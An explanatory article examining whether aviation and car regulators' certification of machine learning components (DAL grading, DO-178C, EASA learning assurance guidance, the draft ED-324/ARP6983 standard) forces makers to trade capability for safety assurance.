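# Machine learning certification in aviation and cars: do industries give up capability for safety guarantees?

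## What certification asks for, and what a capability cost is

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers choose a mathematical structure, usually a neural network, and run a training program that adjusts its numerical parameters on a large set of examples until the outputs are good enough. Makers of aircraft and cars want to use such components for tasks that nobody has managed to write rules for, above all recognising things in camera images, such as a runway, another aircraft or a pedestrian. But public authorities hold both industries to safety rules, and in aviation a new design may not enter service until it is certified, which means an authority has formally found that it meets the rules that apply to it.

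People often say that the aviation and car industries accept weaker products in return for guarantees, installing a less capable system that passes when nobody can show that the most capable learned system is safe. If this is true, it might be a precedent for developers of general AI systems, who could likewise hold back what they cannot vouch for. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "weaker" and "guarantee" mean. Assurance is the planned activity and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough, and it is usually not a mathematical proof. A capability cost is anything useful that a maker gives up to make assurance possible.

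### How aviation grades failures

Aviation engineers start with the whole aircraft and consider its software later. Early in a design, they go through the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working or worked wrongly. They call each such outcome a failure condition and grade it by its effects on the aircraft, crew and passengers. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the grades for large airliners in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). This advisory circular describes one acceptable way to show that a design meets a rule (a "means of compliance"), and applicants may propose another.

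The grade then sets a target for how rarely the failure condition may occur and a development assurance level, or DAL, which determines how rigorously developers must work. The DAL letters are part of the guidelines for airborne software. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), by the computer scientist John Rushby, describes those guidelines, and a set of Rushby's lecture slides shows the letters beside the rates.

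| Failure condition | Typical effect | Usual DAL | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, well within their abilities | D | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possibly injuries | C | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | B | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

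A failure with no safety effect, such as a dead entertainment screen, has no target and falls in level E.

The targets apply to failures of aircraft systems. Developers assure software by following a process, which is more extensive at higher DALs. They do not demonstrate that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

Even for hardware, the 10⁻⁹ figure rests on rough assumptions. It dates back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally, which gives 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA keeps the figure because the resulting safety record has been acceptable, and treats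 it as an aid to engineering judgement. A design must also meet a separate requirement that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure can lead to a catastrophe, however improbable an analyst calculates that failure to be.

When engineers grade a failure, they may take into account that the pilots would notice and correct it in time, as long as the crew's action is not a substitute for sound design. A system that only displays a suggestion, with time for the pilot to reject it, may therefore get a lower grade than the same software would if it moved the controls. This gives the maker of a component that is hard to assure, such as a learned one, a reason to leave a human in charge. The FAA does not think crew errors can yet be quantified, so this allowance for crew action rests on the judgement of pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists.

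### Conventional software and the traceability problem

Engineers can find design mistakes in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance, which is systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in their requirements, design and implementation.

For software, that work follows DO-178C, a set of guidelines that the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Developers start with system requirements from a separate safety process. They refine these into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then into code, keeping records that link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They write tests from the requirements, run them on the code, and measure structural coverage,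 meaning how much of the code the tests exercised. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, explains that the guidelines require coverage of every statement from Level C up and of every decision from Level B up. Level A also requires, roughly, that the tests show each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Rushby points out that measuring coverage not only forces thorough testing but also helps find problems in the requirements and the code. If tests written from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, either the requirements lack detail or the code does something that nobody asked for.

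For a network that decides whether a camera image contains a runway, the high-level requirement is easy to write: find the runway from a given distance in given light. A network is used because nobody can refine that requirement into low-level statements about pixels. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, make this point about such applications generally, and add that a network's code is not comparable to ordinary code. The program that runs a network is short and generic, mostly multiplication and addition, so a single image can exercise almost every line. Full coverage therefore reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour. That behaviour depends on the parameters, perhaps millions of them, which training adjusts together, so a reviewer cannot trace any one parameter to an individual requirement.

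The difficulty begins at Level C, where developers need low-level requirements and statement coverage, neither of which is required at Level D. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, the number of objectives rose from 28 at Level D to 57 at Level C, then to 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A. A network whose failure would be a minor nuisance can therefore meet the existing guidelines much more easily than one whose failure could injure someone. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for compatibility with machine learning and set out what a new one would need. The draft that SAE and EUROCAE have since been writing covers levels only up to DAL C.

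High accuracy is not enough for certification. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, engineers must also find a model's limits and show that its behaviour beyond them, in rare weather or with a degraded sensor, creates no unacceptable risk.

### Approval before sale and certification by the maker

Cars come to market under two systems. Europe and other countries that apply the vehicle regulations of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) require type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle's design before anyone may sell it. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards and the regulator acts afterwards.

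That regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA. It says it certifies no vehicles and issues no approvals, though it has tested for compliance since 1968. NHTSA (2020) describes the standards as minimum performance thresholds for vehicles and equipment. The maker must use "reasonable care" in certifying. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* encourages makers to run the tests in the standards, but also praises self-certification for sparing companies the cost and time of testing under type approval. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, describes the US system as trusting first and verifying later, and type approval as the reverse. It also says many carmakers find the US system more stringent, because NHTSA can pick any new car off a dealer's lot, test it and fine the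 maker. The council has an interest in defending the US system, but carmakers do face a real threat of penalties after sale.

An authority that must approve a product before sale can hold a function back until the maker produces evidence, so the capability cost is a function missing from the product when it goes on sale. A US carmaker can sell a function that runs on a large neural network without first showing any authority how it trained the network, provided the car meets existing standards. Any restraint comes from the company's own caution, including the hazard grades it assigns (automotive safety integrity levels, from A, the lowest, to D), and from fear of what the regulator or the courts may do later.

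Aviation is nearer to type approval. Rushby notes that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines, never software by itself, because many hazards arise when supposedly separate systems interact. But the FAA has too few people to check every step, so FAA-approved engineers employed by the manufacturers do much of the oversight.

### Five kinds of capability cost

Imagine a company with a camera system that recognises the runway as an airliner comes in to land. Its best network does well in trials, and nobody can assure it to the level that an automatic landing would need. The company has several ways out:

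- It can install a smaller model that engineers are able to analyse, and accept that it misses more runways. This is lower accuracy.
- It can leave automatic landing out of the product, a function forgone.
- It can limit the system to daylight, clear weather and a list of surveyed airports, which narrows the operating range. (Engineers call the stated conditions under which a system should work its operational design domain, or ODD.)
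- It can show the output to the pilot, who decides whether to continue: a human kept in charge.
- It can hold on to the network and spend years and a great deal of money on evidence, and pay in delay and expense.

These costs overlap in practice. For example, a system that only advises the pilot also lacks the function of landing the aircraft. Lower accuracy needs separate treatment, though, because establishing it requires testing two systems on the same task and finding that the assured one does worse. The other costs can be found in an approval or an owner's manual, and they imply nothing about accuracy. A network approved only for daylight use could well be the most accurate daylight runway detector ever built.

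A company gives up a function only if it could have provided it. A product may lack a function because the regulator refused it, because the company never asked for approval, or because the engineers could not make it work, and the last of these is not a capability cost. Aviation and cars can serve as a precedent only through cases where a more capable option existed and the demand for assurance ruled it out.

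Conventional avionics already has some of these costs. One design that Rushby discusses puts a simple monitor beside a complicated system. When the monitor detects a violation of a safety requirement, it raises an alarm and the rest of the aircraft ignores the system's output. Losing the function is usually better than letting it malfunction, but if the monitor is wrong, the function is lost needlessly. Delay is another of these costs. The committee that revised DO-178B met from 2005 to 2011, and the authorities recognised the result in 2013, though most of it was an update of guidance from 1992.

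Leaving out a function can also make aircraft less safe. Rushby credits software-based ground proximity warnings with largely ending a type of accident in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground, and which had caused half of all aviation deaths. If regulators had kept such software out because it lacked sufficient assurance, more passengers would have died.

### Three things that people call a guarantee

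Sometimes a guarantee means a mathematical proof that a program meets some condition for every input in a defined set. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, who include engineers at Airbus and Dassault-Aviation, report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that formal verification has replaced some testing at both companies and saved time on repeated work. A proof covers only the stated property. Engineers could prove that a runway detector's output barely changes when the image gets slightly brighter, and still not know whether the detector can find a runway.

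In other cases people mean a statistical bound, where the number of failures in a set of trials shows, at some level of confidence, that the failure rate is below a given number. According to Rushby, the nuclear industry tests the software of its protection systems on random cases to support a claim of, typically, less than one failure in a thousand demands. The method suits trained networks in that the tester need not understand how they work. But showing a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of trials. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 3,000 trials without a failure support a rate of 10⁻³. Supporting 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying by one aircraft, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the test.

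Most of what aviation authorities accept for software is evidence of a disciplined process, and it is the hardest of the three to turn into a number. Rushby calls this a conundrum: the targets are rates of failure, the evidence for software concerns correctness, and it is not obvious why more of the one should deliver less of the other. His answer builds on an idea from the software-reliability researcher Bev Littlewood, which Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, uses to connect the two. Call software perfect if it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so

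P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, set the first factor to 1, and rely on testing to bound the second. Aviation in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, sets the second factor to 1, and relies on the development process to make the first tiny. Taken literally, a rate of 10⁻⁹ would then require odds of a billion to one that Level A software is perfect. Rushby did not believe the odds were that good. From the incidents on record, he estimated that recent aircraft software failed at something like 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. After allowing for the heavy testing of whole aircraft, he thought Level A might reduce the chance of imperfection to only about one in ten thousand. He offered these as rough figures, but no one seems to have much better ones. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway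 acknowledge that aviation software has a good safety record, but observe that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. In their reconstruction of DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon found a general consensus among experts that nearly all of its objectives were necessary, but little agreement about why.

The process also has a known gap: it ensures only that software meets its requirements, so developers who follow it exactly will still implement a bad requirement. Rushby found that essentially all the flight software failures he could trace came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. He was writing before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. With a trained network, the data partly replace written requirements, so a reviewer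 looking for what the developers forgot has to examine the data.

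## EASA's guidance on machine learning

When data replace written requirements, reviewers need criteria for judging the data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs for the EU, published its first plan for artificial intelligence in 2020 and has since been developing an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers state the conditions in which a learned component must work, show that their data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model works on examples not used to train it. So far, learning assurance exists only as guidance and draft rules.

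### The documents and their legal force

EASA began with concept papers describing objectives that it expects to impose later. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) covered a preview in the spring of 2021. That December, EASA published *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* (Issue 01), which dealt only with systems that assist a human. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) followed in March 2024 and added systems that act by themselves under human supervision. EASA warns in Issue 02 that its objectives are not yet "definitive or detailed guidance" and that following them does not guarantee approval.

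NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is the first formal draft of a rule. EASA published it in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of its demands on high-risk systems. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, the work builds on Issue 02, so the guidance fairly indicates what the rule will contain. The first proposal sets general requirements for AI anywhere in aviation. A second is supposed to connect them to the existing rules for each domain, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as the planned date for the second proposal. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal or published the second, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for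 More AI in the Cockpit*.

In the meantime, EASA (2026) has released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, the last issue in its current plan. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller dates this whole phase, including rulemaking, to 2024–2027.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 01 | December 2021 | Systems that assist a human | Non-binding; Issue 02 updates it |
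| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Also systems that act under human supervision | Non-binding; latest final version |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General requirements for the same two groups | Draft rule; comments closed in March 2026, replies pending |
| Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Also advanced automation and more AI techniques | Draft of non-binding guidance; comments closed in August 2026 |
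| Second proposed rule | Planned for 2026 | Links to the rules for each aviation domain | Still to come |

Guidance without legal force can still bind a particular applicant through a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority can write for a novel design feature the existing rules do not cover. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the concept papers to certification projects in this way. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* is also a special condition, built on EASA's framework. The CAA justifies it by saying that the current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover the subject.

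A company that starts a project now therefore has to settle many of the requirements with EASA as it goes, and EASA may later revise them. This takes time and money even if EASA eventually approves everything the company asked for.

### Who holds authority at each level

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the human hands over to them. The definitions below are from Proposed Issue 03, as summarised in *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay explaining that document's opening chapters. The right-hand column applies each definition to an imaginary camera system that recognises runways.

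| Level | Who holds authority | What the runway camera might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sort stored runway images |
| 1A | The human decides; the AI sharpens what the human perceives | Outline the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | The human decides; the AI helps with the choice | Recommend landing or going around |
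| 2A | The AI can act towards the human's goal; the human can override it | Steer the approach that the pilot has selected |
| 2B | Human and AI pursue a shared goal; the human can override and is still mainly responsible | Divide the work of landing with the pilot as conditions change |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts; a distant human steps in when alerted | Land the aircraft while a supervisor on the ground stands by |
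| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no human involved | Land with nobody supervising |

The biggest change is between Levels 2B and 3A, where responsibility moves from the person to the system. For Level 3, EASA is considering two substitutes for a pilot who watches continuously. One is a remote person who intervenes only when alerted. The other is an independent "operational oversight system" that imitates a watchful human, so one automated system would supervise another.

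These levels are separate from the development assurance levels, which depend on how bad a failure would be. A Level 1 system can be highly critical if a pilot is likely to act on its advice with no time to check it. EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence to ask for.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, would give AI less authority than EASA would. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and cautions against rules that could grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That would seem to rule out most of Level 2. The association has an interest in protecting its members' jobs as well as their safety, but EASA shares its worry about supervision. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human in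 the loop is not enough. The person needs training, timely alerts, a working override and a role that is realistic when things go wrong. So a maker who keeps a pilot in charge to make the network easier to approve also has to show that the pilot can actually supervise it.

The timing of the higher levels is unclear. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects to approve nothing at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and nothing at 3B until 2050. EASA's statements in the article contain no dates.

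### What the guidance leaves out

Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of training. In supervised learning, engineers supply the right answer with each example, such as the position of the runway in each photograph. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for patterns without these answers. The model must also be frozen, meaning its parameters no longer change once EASA has approved it. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the draft rule covers the same two levels and kinds of learning.

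EASA told Halldale that the draft rule "deliberately sets boundaries". At first it will limit how critical a learned system may be, and it will bar safety-related systems from learning in service. Engineers may retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a documented change process. If a runway detector performs poorly at a newly resurfaced airport, the operator has to report the problem and wait for an update, whereas a system that learned in flight might in principle adjust within days.

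EASA's choice limits capability by ruling out learning in service and by causing delay. It is hard to say how much aviation loses as a result. A network that kept learning could also get worse, or learn something different on each aircraft, and the tests done before approval would then apply to a model that no longer existed. EASA has no comparison showing that continuous learning would have made any aircraft system more accurate, and a model frozen at approval could be the better product.

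Proposed Issue 03 relaxes several of the limits. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, usually in simulation, and symbolic AI, in which a reasoning engine draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft also covers large language models and combinations of machine learning and symbolic AI, and that it allows some use of off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality. The additions that EASA announced do not include learning in service. Reinforcement learning does not require it, because engineers can freeze the model after training.

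The essay quotes EASA's draft as saying that artificial general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". EASA confines itself to narrow systems, which are built for specific jobs in defined contexts. Language models are in scope, so what a model is used for seems to matter more than the breadth of what it could do. Engineers can describe the job of a language model that suggests radio frequencies to a pilot, but they can't do the same for a system meant to do anything, and without that description nobody can say what data would be sufficient or which situations the tests should include. EASA may have other reasons for the exclusion, but this one follows directly from how learning assurance works. The exclusion would reduce capability only if it kept out an existing general system that could do useful work in an aircraft.

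### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side, the finished parts at the bottom, and tests at each level of detail going up the right. EASA adds a second V to make a W. The first V covers the data and training, and ends with a verified model. The second covers the software and hardware that will run the model on the aircraft. The ordinary processes for whole systems still apply above the W.

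**Operational domain.** Developers first describe the conditions in which the whole system will work, which EASA calls the operational domain. They then write a more detailed description for the learned part, called its operational design domain (ODD). For the runway camera, the ODD might give ranges for distance, approach angle, sun position, visibility and runway surface. EASA treats the two descriptions as a "proxy" for traceability, because engineers can at least check whether an input fell within the declared conditions.

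**Data requirements.** The ODD then determines what data the team needs. A data set is complete if it covers the ODD sufficiently, and representative if conditions occur in it about as often as they will in service. These two goals can conflict. Landings in low sun on a wet runway may be rare, so a representative set has few of them, while a complete set needs enough to test. Covering every combination of conditions is also impractical. Ten conditions, each split into five bands, give 5¹⁰ combinations, so even one image of each would mean nearly ten million images. EASA also wants correct labels, a record of where the data came from, and independent training and test sets.

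**Training.** The team chooses a type of model and a measure of error for the training program to reduce. A model that is too simple misses real patterns in the data (bias). One that is too flexible for the amount of data may fit chance features of the training examples and do worse on new ones (variance). EASA wants developers to address this trade-off explicitly and document their choice.

**Generalisation.** The next thing to establish is how well the model does on examples outside its training data. Suppose the team tests it on *n* independent examples that played no part in training or in choosing the model, and it gets a fraction *ê* wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, a standard result in statistics bounds the true error rate *e* under the same conditions:

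e ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the extra margin is about 1.2 percentage points. The bound holds only if the test images are a fair sample of what the aircraft will meet, which is why so much of learning assurance concerns data. The bound is also far above the failure rates in aviation's safety targets.

**Robustness.** A model that performs well on average can still fail badly in particular situations. So the team also tests it on edge cases, which are unusual in one respect, and corner cases, which are unusual in several respects at once. It also tests the model on noisy and blurred images and on inputs from outside the ODD. A small change in the image should not cause a large change in the output.

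**Implementation.** Developers usually train a network on large computers and then convert it for the aircraft's smaller ones, for instance by rounding its parameters to fewer digits. The converted network computes a slightly different function, so they must verify it again on the target hardware. Heavy compression may reduce accuracy, though limited computing power is as much a cause of that as certification.

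Afterwards, an independent check reviews the data and the learning process, and the team puts the trained model into a machine learning constituent. From the outside, a constituent behaves like an ordinary aircraft part, so systems engineers can use their usual methods on it. Monitoring continues in service in case operating conditions come to differ from those in the data.

Issue 02 includes trial applications in which EASA and its partners partly applied these objectives, such as a landing system by the Swiss company Daedalean and automatic taxiing with Boeing. SAE and EUROCAE are drafting a more detailed industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

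### What the available methods can show

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out whether developers have usable methods for the hardest of these steps. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, and the conclusions are theirs, not EASA's.

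The team used three aviation tasks. The first was to transcribe air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of no more than 10% of words wrong whatever the accent or background noise. The second was to find dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was to train a network to reproduce the lookup tables of a collision avoidance system for drones. The team tried methods on small practice data sets first, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation data.

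The results on data were the least reassuring. From more than 80 references, Galibert and colleagues identified over fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. Ideally a tool would measure each factor separately, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a subset, mostly because the methods were designed for other purposes. They gave "fuzzy" information, as the team called it, that an expert must interpret. Some worked on tables or images, but the tests on speech produced nothing helpful. Still, the team dismissed few of the methods and found the overall results encouraging. It recommended combining several methods, using the ODD to plan data collection and then the trained model's mistakes to find what is missing.

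They also found that developers misunderstand generalisation bounds. Some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with performance on new data, so a developer who uses them to choose between networks could pick the worse one.

A systematic review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) similarly found that no single certification method is sufficient at every level of criticality. Mathematical verification, monitoring in operation and restrictions on a system's architecture each meet only some of the objectives.

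A system that meets a 95% target for damage detection could still be wrong in one case in twenty. That figure is not directly comparable with a failure rate per flight hour, but it suggests why EASA wants to begin with less critical uses. The damage detector assists an inspector, who can look again. If it were the only check on the aircraft, the same accuracy would be alarming. EASA's limit comes from what learned systems can do and what engineers can show about them, not only from caution.

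### Whether the guidance favours simpler models

EASA plans for opaque models and looks for ways to manage them. Issue 02 applies to "machine learning (ML) and its deep learning (DL) subset", and deep learning means networks with many layers, which are the hardest to interpret. The challenges that EASA set out to address include "limits to human comprehension of the ML application behaviour". Its definition of scope does not forbid networks above some size or tell developers to take a less accurate model when it is easier to explain, although one would expect such rules if aviation accepted weaker models in return for guarantees.

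The 2026 conference paper states that "the level of explanation should be fit for the safety and operational context." A pilot in flight needs to know what the system recommends and whether it is working within its limits. Engineers and accident investigators need more technical detail. None of them needs to follow the arithmetic of the whole network. The European Cockpit Association wants a stricter standard. It considers systems unsuitable if people cannot understand their inputs, processing and decisions. Read literally, this would exclude most deep networks. If EASA adopted that position, the common claim about aviation would be much closer to the truth.

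Pressure towards simpler models can also come in through the evidence. The test-set bound above has no term for the size of the network, so a large model and a small one face the same test. Another family of bounds works from the training data and charges a model for its flexibility. In the crudest version, if the training program could have ended up with any of *N* different models, the margin becomes

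√( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

With 100,000 training images and 95% confidence, a model with 100 parameters of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible settings, and the formula gives a margin of about 5 percentage points. For a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, the margin is over 1,000 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Researchers have much tighter bounds, but the example shows how a neutral-sounding demand for a "guarantee" could exclude a large network that does well in tests. An authority that accepts good test data as evidence of generalisation puts far less pressure on developers to keep networks small.

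One passage in Issue 02 supports the common claim more directly. EASA observes that learned systems still predominate in the applications it receives, but that meeting aviation's safety standards "pushes certain applicants towards a renewed set of knowledge-based AI approaches". So some companies change technique because of what they expect to have to prove. EASA does not name them or compare the two kinds of system on the same task, and knowledge-based systems may work just as well for some jobs. The passage is evidence that assurance affects the design choices companies make for themselves, but not that those choices reduce accuracy.

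### Net safety benefit

Proposed Issue 03 also includes the opposite trade, in which EASA would accept less assurance to gain a useful capability. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer could have its required assurance level lowered by one. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would decide whether to grant it. EASA would also allow evidence from "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data in service.

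EASA already has a policy of this kind for conventional equipment. In *Net Safety Benefit* (2021), a non-binding memorandum, EASA concedes that certification has traditionally considered the harm equipment might cause by failing and generally given no credit for accidents it might prevent. Most helicopter accidents in Europe over the previous ten years had involved small helicopters, and EASA thought better awareness or automatic stabilisation would have helped their pilots. Such equipment existed, but it was often not installed because of the cost of showing compliance.

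The policy allows a reduction of one level, for example from DAL B to DAL C, under narrow conditions:

- The aircraft must be a single-engine aeroplane or a small helicopter in one of the listed certification categories.
- The equipment must address a safety concern that EASA has already identified in its annual review or its European safety plan.
- The change must not extend what the aircraft may do, for instance by allowing a fair-weather aircraft to fly on instruments.

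An applicant first carries out the normal hazard assessment. The severity of each failure and its permitted probability stay the same, and only the rigour of development changes. A board then weighs the benefits against the risks case by case, and may refuse. EASA uses a board because these judgements have proved to be qualitative and "somewhat subjective". EASA will not accept DAL D for a catastrophic failure, and may set further limits when DAL D software guards against a hazardous failure.

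The essay on Issue 03 describes the same one-level credit and a similar board, but mentions none of the three conditions above. The draft also bars credit for the most catastrophic failures, which seems stricter than the memorandum's refusal of DAL D. The third condition would matter a great deal for AI if it carried over. A network that warned pilots about traffic might qualify for credit, but one that let an aircraft land in fog where it previously could not would get none, because it would add a capability.

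A reduction from C to D would help a neural network more than most equipment, since it would remove the need for low-level requirements. EASA warns in the memorandum of a related risk with conventional software, where the drop from C to D may allow a lighter method of compliance and so give the applicant credit twice for the same benefit.

All this seems to conflict with EASA's statement in the 2026 conference paper that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The two positions are consistent if the expectation is about accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system prevents 4 accidents per million flight hours, and that its own faults cause 0.1 if it is developed to DAL C and 0.5 if it is developed to DAL D. The net reduction is 3.9 accidents with DAL C and 3.5 with DAL D. But if DAL C is so expensive that only a fifth of owners install the system, the reduction across the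 fleet is about 0.8, compared with 2.8 if four-fifths install the cheaper DAL D version, so insisting on DAL C would lead to more deaths.

If the expectation is about evidence for each component, though, EASA would be lowering it, within limits. The invented figure of 0.5 is also the weak point of the argument, because no one has good measurements of how many more faults get through at DAL D than at DAL C, for ordinary software or for networks. The benefit is easier to measure, given enough flying, so EASA's board would have to weigh an estimated gain against a loss of assurance that is mostly a matter of judgment.

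## The draft SAE and EUROCAE standard for learned components

EASA's guidance sets objectives and leaves industry to work out most of the detailed methods for meeting them. For machine learning, a joint committee of SAE International (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114) is doing this work. Its members come from industry, universities and the aviation authorities. They are writing a single standard, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for running neural networks, predicts that authorities will recognise the standard as a means of compliance. A company could then follow a published text instead of settling each requirement with EASA or the FAA.

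The draft standard is behind schedule. The committee began work in 2019, and its first report was due within six months, according to *WG-114*, the group's official EUROCAE page. SAE published that report, the statement of concerns about existing standards, in April 2021. By August 2025, when members presented SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) at an FAA meeting, they had reached a seventh draft. SAE's first ballot on the standard had closed that April with about 1,800 comments, which the committee was still working through. Such ballots usually collect editorial corrections as well as disagreements, so the number reflects the remaining work more than the strength of opposition. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026.

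The standard had not appeared by the end of June, and in October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper from the same month, also describes it as a draft. The title has become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a "process standard" for the "certification approval" of products implementing AI, whereas the current title refers to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning.

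### The machine learning constituent

Aviation standards come in layers. ARP4754B covers the development of whole systems. Below it, DO-178C covers individual pieces of software and DO-254 covers individual pieces of electronic hardware. Engineers call these pieces items. None of the three standards covers collecting data or training a model. The committee leaves all three unchanged and adds a new layer between the system and its items.

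The unit of that layer is the machine learning constituent. The committee defines it as a bounded set of one or more models, together with the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a whole for assurance. For a camera that recognises runways, the constituent would include the network, the code that crops and scales each image, and the code that turns the network's output into a position. A constituent may be part of a single item or spread over several, for instance when one processor prepares the images and another runs the network.

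In September 2025, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explained in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the extra layer is necessary. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. Engineers have to show that the model on the aircraft performs like the one they trained, and they can't do that by checking each item separately. If a network runs across two chips, neither chip produces an output that engineers could compare with the trained model's.

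The connection between the new layer and DO-178C is still unsettled. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the draft for a network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. They found it unclear how the constituent's requirements should connect to the high-level software requirements that DO-178C starts from, and proposed treating the two sets of requirements as equal.

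Valot and colleagues write the software requirements as statistics rather than exact outputs, because nobody can write down the weight that the network should report for a given set of sensor readings. On test data, the average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. There must also be enough test data to show, with 99% probability, that the average error across the whole operating domain is within 5% of the average measured on the test data.

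They then divide the model in two. The sequence of additions and multiplications becomes an ordinary design description, from which engineers write the code. The trained parameters go in a separate data file, so the team can retrain the model without changing the code. This works around the shortage of low-level requirements that makes DAL C so hard for a network to meet. Reviewers can trace each line of code to the arithmetic, and they rely on the data and test results to justify the parameters.

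### What the first issue leaves out

The first issue of the standard covers models that engineers train by supervised learning on the ground and do not change in service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic systems. Developers first carry out the normal hazard assessment, and they may not use the standard for any item assigned a level above DAL C. The corresponding limits for air traffic systems are AL 3 and SWAL 2, which are on separate scales.

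The committee is still working on some of the omitted topics. It plans to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in a second issue, and EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the date for an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security, and the committee is preparing separate reports on both.

Unsupervised learning is probably one of the deferred techniques, though the committee's plans do not name it. The draft does not cover the helicopter system's second model, which is meant to make the weight estimator safer. That model is trained without labels and detects sensor readings unlike anything in the training data.

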